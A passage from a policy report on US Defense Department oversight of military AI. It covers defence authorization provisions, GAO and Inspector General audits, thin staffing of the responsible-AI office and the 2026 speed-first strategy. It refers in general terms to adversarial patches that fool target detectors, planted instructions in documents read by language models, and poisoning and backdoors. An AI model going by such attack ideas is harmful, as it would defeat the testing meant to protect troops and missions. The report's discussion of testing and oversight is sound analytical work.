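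*The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, describes the act's provisions as binding legislative requirements that arrived alongside a mandate for "wartime speeds" of AI adoption. Program managers will have to satisfy both. According to Lawfare, AI security is one area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, which is a reason to expect sections 1512 and 1513 to have some effect. Lawfare is less hopeful about the assessment framework, which might emphasize safety less than the text of the law suggests.

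### The bill for 2027

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027 does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so it adds no duties yet. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that after the House passed its version in July, the bill faced difficulty in the Senate, where Democrats had blocked their chamber's own version over the war in Iran. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's. POGO (2026), a watchdog group that campaigns on defence spending, has since called the act "almost done".

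LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that the drafts cover autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. The Senate committee's proposal to make DOT&E responsible for testing weapons against adaptive enemies would give more work to an office that has shrunk. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. That disagreement may explain why legislators want more of these duties in statute.

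An early draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee included an "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" and a framework for the rapid deployment of AI models. Such reporting could pass what one program learns to others with similar detectors, which the test manuals do little to arrange. It would work best for weaknesses that testers find, because a crew in the field can't report that a detector missed a truck if nobody saw the truck.

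## Evidence of use: audits, adoption and the 2026 AI strategy

The department does not appear to have published how many projects have completed a SHIELD assessment, or how many have tested an AI system against attack. The public evidence comes from CDAO presentations, several audits and a few outside studies, and most of it concerns policies, staff and contracts. Auditors found that the department kept its responsible-AI guidance but assigned few people to it, and officials told the auditors that projects don't always follow it closely. Since January 2026 the department's leaders have ordered programs to put speed first.

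### What the CDAO has reported

In his September 2025 keynote slides, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Johnson described the Toolkit's features but gave no figures for users, completed assessments or tests. Besides the short "rapid deployment" version and the mapping to the military's safety standard, he listed mappings to NIST's risk framework and to IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethical concerns in system design. He also described an AI Assurance Portal, where teams can share tools and documents for others to reuse. If the truck detector's team posted its attack tests there, a team with a similar detector could start from them. Johnson acknowledged obstacles, including workforce gaps and immature testing.

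The CDAO may not know how many teams have used the Toolkit. In 2024 Brooks presented it as a way to collect lessons for policy and track how responsible AI affects mission success, but the dashboard for monitoring projects was still in development and the web application stored no answers. User accounts could now let the office count registered users, but some of them may never have opened the questions on attack.

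HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a commercial summary of the department's budget papers, describes plans for several pilots and validation exercises of the Toolkit in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The CDAO doesn't appear to have published the results. Even a small pilot could have compared teams that answered item 5.1.3 with teams that never saw it, to see whether the question leads to harder tests.

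The office does publish figures for GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial language models. The CDAO's *Organization* page reported in 2026 that the platform had a million users, who had entered nearly 40 million prompts. Many of those users have probably asked a model to read documents from outside the department, any of which could contain a planted instruction.

### The October 2026 audit

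The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has produced the most direct evidence. A Senate report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025 called for a review of how the department implements and oversees its responsible-AI guidance. GAO questioned officials and examined AI projects, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), from selected components of the department. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026.

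GAO found that the CDAO had supported the work since 2022 but had trouble with collaboration and staffing. The main forum for collaboration has been the Responsible AI Working Council since May 2021. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's findings that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including the generative AI version of the Toolkit. That version came out on 11 December 2024, so work on it explains the start of the gap better than the eight months after its release.

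Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it set up its own governance. This kind of isolation can leave one component exposed to an attack that another has already discovered. If the Navy discovers that a printed patch defeats its ship detector, the Army needs to know before it fields a truck detector trained in a similar way, and the council would have been an obvious place to pass on the warning.

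Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI positions by February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month. If each person had reviewed one use a week, three people would have needed 126 weeks, or almost two and a half years, and a full staff of ten would have needed about 38 weeks. The office's job is to support projects rather than inspect all of them, which three people could hardly have begun to do.

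Officials also acknowledged that the department's AI weapons and projects don't always adhere closely to its guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for target recognition and for counter-camouflage, the kinds of system for which adversarial patches matter most. The admission doesn't establish that any of these weapons is easy to fool, because the guidelines cover much besides attack and a program could skip a worksheet but still have hired a highly capable red team.

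The admission seems to conflict with the CDAO's *Responsible AI* page, where the office still wrote in December 2025 that the department develops and deploys only AI that is aligned with the ethical principles. Both statements can be true, because the principles are broad enough for a project to satisfy them while ignoring much of the detailed guidance. But if the department reads them that way, outsiders can learn very little about a particular detector from its assurance.

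GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the staffing problem. The recommendations would help people share what they know about attacks, but they wouldn't require programs to test for them. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues, because the department had agreed to them but hadn't completed them.

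### Earlier audits of policy and contracts

For an earlier report on buying AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), GAO compared the department's documents with information from 13 private companies with AI expertise. It found that the department had no overall guidance on acquiring AI, and no timeline or concrete plan for writing it. The companies stressed the importance of considering intellectual property and data rights when negotiating a contract, which is also when a buyer can secure the model access needed for a strong attack test.

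GAO told the Army, Navy and Air Force to write their guidance once the department had issued its own, so all three had to wait when the CDAO was late. In May 2025 the CDAO's draft "decision aid" was still under internal review. Some Navy commands had started drafting their own policies instead of waiting.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found a similar delay in the CDAO's basic policies. Evaluators reviewed documents and interviewed officials from four offices between January 2023 and June 2024. They had also planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI, but narrowed the review after finding the policies unfinished. A directive to define the CDAO's role was due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft two years later. An instruction on the department's AI activities was also still a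 draft. More than 60 official documents were still formally assigned to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO.

The evaluators mentioned the Toolkit as a product of the Pathway and quoted the CDAO's description of it as voluntary, but they didn't examine whether programs used it. They did find that the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and that each worried its responsibilities overlapped with the other's. This dispute bears on attacks because the Chief Information Officer is responsible for protecting information systems and the CDAO for AI, and a printed patch that fools an AI model doesn't fit clearly under either.

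The unfinished instruction could have been used to make attack testing compulsory across the department. When the evaluators reported, the CDAO still answered directly to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Another official must now sign the instruction, which the CDAO spent years drafting.

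For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, auditors looked at actual contracts. They reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and analysed 44 related contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Four of the acquisitions were the Defense Department's:

- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot;
- Cyclops, computer vision that helps an Army combat vehicle find targets;
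- Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to provide AI infrastructure and testing;
- Maven, which analyses imagery to pick out potential targets for people to assess.

GAO chose the sample for variety, so its results don't generalize to the whole department. But officials at Maven, one of the Pentagon's best-known AI projects, said their early contracts lacked the AI requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable. They have since been adding metrics and requirements for model performance. If a contract doesn't require a model to resist attack, the vendor hasn't breached it when an adversarial patch defeats the model, and the government may have to pay for the repair.

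Officials from all the agencies GAO studied struggled to decide how to test AI. They also said they had worked out on their own how to buy it and would benefit from vetted contract terms. The CDAO's planned acquisition toolkit, with its standard contract language, would have met this need. No departmental policy required officials to record what they learned. If the Cyclops team had found that its contract denied testers access to the model, it would have had no duty to warn the next buyer.

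| Audit | Evidence | Department's reply | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, June 2023 | Information from 13 companies, department documents, interviews | Agreed with all four recommendations | All four open in August 2026 |
| DoD Office of Inspector General, November 2024 | Policies, interviews at four offices | Neither agreed nor disagreed | One of two recommendations closed |
| GAO, April 2026 | 13 acquisitions, four of them at the department | Agreed to collect lessons learned | Changes planned |
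| GAO, October 2026 | AI projects at selected components, interviews | Agreed with both recommendations | Too recent to judge |

On 29 June 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General's memo *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) opened a review of recommendations that the department had not yet carried out, including those from 2024. The memo also lists a classified February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has integrated Maven, so auditors may know more about attacks on the department's most important detectors than they can publish.

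### Outside studies of testing

Outside experts have concentrated on whether the department can test AI at all. In 2023 the National Academies concluded that the Department of the Air Force could not yet successfully incorporate AI into its systems, and would not be able to without significant improvements in testing. Their study described earlier testing as notoriously short of resources, although a group of testers set up by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had recently improved it. That judgement is now mainly of historical value because the CDAO's test frameworks and the binding test manuals came out in 2024, although the manuals gave testers duties without supplying specialists to carry them out.

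In *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, March 2025), a study of how the department tests AI and autonomous systems, Josh Wallin called for quick, repeated testing that can keep up with the technology. For a detector that changes every month, a short attack test on each version would be more useful than one long trial of the first. This approach would also reduce the conflict between testing and speed, provided programs have people and tools ready before each update arrives.

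### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, a six-page memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the military to become an "AI-first" force. Unlike the Toolkit's questions, the Secretary's orders bind the offices to which he addressed them.

Hegseth gave one paragraph to responsible AI, under a heading that replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He told the CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. The paragraph doesn't mention the five ethical principles, security or testing. A benchmark for truthful answers might catch a crudely poisoned model, but it would probably miss a backdoor or a weakness to prompt injection.

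The same paragraph gives the acquisition office 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department's leaders are evidently willing to impose a standard clause on AI vendors when they care enough about its subject. The memorandum does not order a similar clause on independent attack testing.

In the memorandum, Hegseth also listed test and evaluation, along with authorizations to operate, among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. The duty to test AI systems against evasion and poisoning comes from Manual 5000.101, so the board could presumably waive it, but it couldn't waive initial operational testing, which the law requires. Hegseth didn't require the board to publish its waivers, and Congress may not hear of them unless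 another law requires notice, as one does for the senior review of autonomous weapons.

Hegseth also wants vendors' newest models in service within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Quick updates may improve security, because attackers have had less time to study a new model and it may resist known attacks better. But each new model also needs a new test. If attack testing took three weeks for the analyst's assistant, as it did when team B tested the truck detector, the program would have nine days left to fix any flaws and test again.

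The CDAO's new metrics could put further pressure on testers. Hegseth told the office to measure how quickly the main AI projects deploy, how much people use them, and how much impact they have on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and impact. A program that pauses for an attack test will appear slower, and none of the metrics count what the test finds. A successful attack might show up as reduced impact, but only after it has harmed a mission and someone has noticed.

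Swarm Forge, a project in the strategy, could improve attack testing because it brings combat units and technology companies together to try out ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". A unit told to fight against a drone's detector has a strong incentive to print a patch that fools it. The CDAO has since reported that Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to use in the field in 90 days, but it didn't report how well they worked against an opponent who tried to deceive them.

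### The case for speed and its critics

The department argues for speed on the premise that military AI is a race. In the strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He said slow approvals are themselves "operational risks" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary to whom the CDAO now reports, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

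Critics answer that an untested system may not deliver the expected advantage. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned at the launch of Wallin's study that competition with China could lead to too little testing, leaving troops to discover on the battlefield that their systems don't work as intended. He added that "the adversary always gets a vote", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

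The Council on Foreign Relations' August 2025 article *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* supports faster adoption but calls the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy". It also criticises the decision to move the CDAO down the hierarchy. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it had let the CDAO work much more quickly.

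The truck detector shows how far each side can be right. Suppose a drone crew finds 60 of 100 trucks by eye. With the detector it finds 95 if the trucks are bare and 31 if all of them carry team B's patch, because the crew now relies on the software. If the enemy covers a share q of its trucks, the expected number found is

95(1 − q) + 31q = 95 − 64q

This is more than 60 as long as q is below about 0.55. A commander who expects few patches should therefore field the flawed detector at once, as Hegseth would wish. If patches become common, the crew will do worse with the detector than without it. But the commander can work this out only if someone has run team B's test. Based on team A's figure of 91 alone, the detector would seem better than the crew however many patches the enemy used.

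The department's best reply is that it can learn in the field and update its systems "faster than the enemy can adapt", as Hegseth put it. This works well for faults that users can see, such as a chatbot's absurd answers, but much less well when nobody notices that a system has missed a hidden truck or left out a troop movement. Testing before deployment is hard to replace for attacks that cause these unnoticed failures.

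### Where the Pathway, the Toolkit and the division stand

Hegseth's strategy does not withdraw, replace or name the Pathway or the Toolkit. It orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, which gives the office a reason to revise both documents. In October 2026 GAO still treated responsible AI as the department's approach and the CDAO as the office that oversees it. The directive on autonomous weapons still relies on the Pathway's definition of robust AI, at least until the department finishes rewriting the directive. If the department withdrew the Pathway before then, it would have to supply the definition some other way.

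The Toolkit remained available after the new strategy, with little visible change. In February 2026 the CDAO still offered it as a way to align projects with the ethical principles, now under the Department of War's name. The CDAO's *Resources* page listed both versions in June, but had no responsible-AI document newer than December 2024. By July the menu on the office's website had shrunk to Leadership, News, Careers and Tradewinds, its technology marketplace. Program managers can still find the Toolkit if they know its name, but are less likely to come across it otherwise.

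The fate of the responsible-AI division is less clear. According to HigherGov, the budget line that paid for its work fell from about $13 million in fiscal year 2024 to $9.3 million in 2025, and the department requested nothing for 2026. The department was moving the money and activities elsewhere, so the lack of a request doesn't mean that the work stopped. But Vincent reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff from the CDAO in 2025, along with the abolition of the office's technology directorate.

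GAO counted three filled positions, so some responsible-AI staff remained in February 2026. In September the CDAO's *Leadership* page listed no chief of responsible AI. One biography there mentions an "AI Assessment and Assurance division", which may have absorbed the responsible-AI staff or may be a separate group of testers. The page does list an expert on attacks, Davey Gibian, who wrote *Hacking Artificial Intelligence*, a reference book on adversarial machine learning. He is the deputy chief for the warfighter mission area, and his job is to get AI to commanders and troops.
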